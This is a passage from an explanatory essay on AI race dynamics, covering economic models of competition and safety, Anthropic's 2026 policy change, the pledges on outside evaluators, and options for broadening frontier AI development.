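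The effect on safety also depends on who enters. According to *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a race to the bottom is more likely when firms' technologies are more alike. If so, a newcomer that trains a close copy of existing models would be worse for safety than one with a different approach. Choi and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which firms wait too long because each hopes to learn from the others' mistakes.

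Two rivals may also restrain themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Both risk losing everything if they get too far ahead of that knowledge. They race if the danger is low and pace themselves if it is high, because racing is then no longer worth the risk. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen, depending largely on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The model has only two firms, but adding a third would give the others another rival whose hidden progress they had to worry about.

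All these models assume large rewards for being first. A critique in Lawfare objects that AI competition has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy new methods, and that customers can easily switch away from the first product. If so, a lead is worth less and companies have less reason to sacrifice safety for it, though they may still act as if the rewards were large.

Racing can damage safety research as well as safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research. So even a new developer with its own safety team could leave everyone else knowing less if it kept its findings secret.

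### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's earlier safety policy set required safeguards for each level of capability. As Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had also committed to pausing development if it could not keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge for cases in which it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused and the others did not, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do its safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

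In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition: its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the US government had been slow to act, and no single company could meet some of the later requirements. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its word.

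The same policy had earlier encouraged imitation. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, hoping to start a "race to the top", and says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The Bletchley Park summit took place in the same period, so those companies were also under pressure from governments.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on developers to slow down so safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop the necessary tools. Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

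Both companies have since fallen short of fully independent evaluation. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it for the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and some evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody with such ties should do these evaluations.

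OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of groups but concluded that the terms did not match Altman's pledge. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce begins with six weeks. Neither has access close to an employee's, and none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. In October, OpenAI had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

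On 29 September six companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to monitor their systems and work with an outside auditor (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, so it leaves the incentive to race unchanged.

The number of developers did not change in any of these cases, so they cannot show the effect of adding one. Anthropic might have dropped its pledge even if it had had only one serious rival. Weakening a pledge also does not necessarily weaken safeguards, and Anthropic says it will maintain its existing protections. The September pledges followed a series of incidents at both companies, so Altman may have been responding to the same events as Amodei rather than following his example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds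 only limited evidence on whether voluntary measures of this kind work in the long run.

In these cases, companies copied some of their rivals' safeguards, so rivalry does not always drive safeguards down. But a copied promise may be weaker than the original, even when there are only a few companies.

### Other costs of more developers

A new frontier developer needs safety staff, and experienced people are scarce. Glass.ai estimated that four companies had 373 safety staff, an average of about 93 each. If a fifth company hired all its safety staff from those four, the average would fall to about 75, and each company would still have to run its own tests, monitoring and security. The loss would be smaller if the newcomer recruited people the existing companies had overlooked, such as those Corvino met in Beijing.

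Standards would probably vary more as well, and one careless developer could be enough to cause a disaster. France's Mistral failed the Future of Life Institute's index, and the leading Chinese companies have published few safety results. A new lab in Canada or Japan wouldn't necessarily be careless, but these examples show that being small or outside the American industry doesn't guarantee care.

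Agreements also become harder to reach with more developers. If each developer independently had a 90 per cent chance of accepting a proposed limit, all six in a group of six would accept 53 per cent of the time, but all twelve in a group of twelve would accept only 28 per cent of the time. In practice, one developer's decision can influence another's, as Altman's pledge may have done, and an agreement can succeed without every developer. But a limit on speed is unusually vulnerable to a single holdout, because the holdout gains most when everyone else slows down.

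### The case against leaving it to a few companies

If a few companies build all the frontier models, they can shape the rules for those models. Critics quoted by CNBC compare this to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. The companies may press for weak rules that cost them little, or for strict rules that only they can afford to follow. On strict rules, Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms and their profits.

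A rule can be good even if it benefits the companies that support it. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita explains that firms may support a common rule because it relieves them of the pressure to keep up with less careful rivals. Sincere and self-serving companies might both ask for regulation, so the terms a company proposes are better evidence of its motives than the request itself. Anthropic's policy, for instance, recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, and a rule that exempted those developers would be harder to explain as an attempt to keep them out.

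Even an honest agreement among the leaders would reflect their interests. Gan's common rule maximises the labs' combined value and leaves out their customers' interests and most of the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Another frontier developer would not represent the public either, because it would have its own product to sell and, as a latecomer, might want looser rules so that it could catch up. Researchers with no model to sell would be better critics, provided that the companies do not pay them.

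Concentration in one country also gives that country's government control over access, as the order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed. A frontier lab elsewhere would offer some protection against this, though it would probably still depend on American chips. Open-weight models also offer some protection, at far lower cost.

### Four ways to broaden the field

Proposals to broaden AI development differ mainly in what they would add more of.

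| Design | What it multiplies | New frontier developers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National frontier labs | Competitors, and countries with their own models | One for each country | Adds to the race if the labs succeed |
| A pooled international lab | Countries with a say in one project | One | Members must agree on its purpose and pace |
| Public evaluators | Checks on existing models | None | Developers control access |
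| Grants of compute or model access | Research groups and topics | None | Recipients rarely see how a frontier model develops |

**National frontier labs** are the hardest to justify on safety grounds because they fit the race models most closely. Each would need to come close to the lead to give its country real independence, and an extra competitor does the most harm near the lead. Leicht's cost estimate also suggests that few countries could afford such a lab alone.

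A pooled lab would add one competitor where separate national projects would add several. If its members merged existing projects, the number of competitors could even fall, which Armstrong and colleagues consider the most helpful change in that number. Sharing research would help too. Gan finds that if every lab immediately published what it learned about capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Bengio's network would come close to this among its members, but its secrecy would mean they still raced with outsiders.

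Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can make the race safer in some circumstances, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful. Gan is less optimistic that a single lab can lead by example. When one of several evenly matched labs slows down a little, the others slow down too only if the prize is large enough relative to what each lab would be worth without it, and otherwise they speed up. The prize must be more than three times that worth with three labs, and more than fifteen times with five. A cautious lab would therefore find it harder to get others to follow when there are more labs, and a government might later order it to compete.

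Public evaluators do not take part in the race, and they could make restraint easier by revealing progress that firms would otherwise hide. Britain's institute has already led companies to change their safeguards. But evaluators are in a weak position when their access is voluntary, as OpenAI's agreements illustrate, and NPR found that both companies and evaluators consider the science of testing far from adequate. Adding evaluators who use the same tests would not fix that. Giving evaluators a legal right of access would help more than creating more institutes without one.

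**Grants of compute or model access** widen the range of research topics the most, because recipients can study questions that no company has reason to study. Britain's Alignment Project already combines funding with cloud credits. Even a generous grant would leave a university far from the frontier, so these grants are unlikely to create another competitor by accident.

Successful safety research may affect the race, whoever does it. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if labs kept to their original speed. But the labs speed up in response, so the risk falls only to 66 per cent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, faster progress on safety makes restraint easier, because firms that keep pace with it give up less profit. The two models differ in how firms earn money and in whether firms can react to one another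 along the way. No study of real developers has yet established which model is more accurate.
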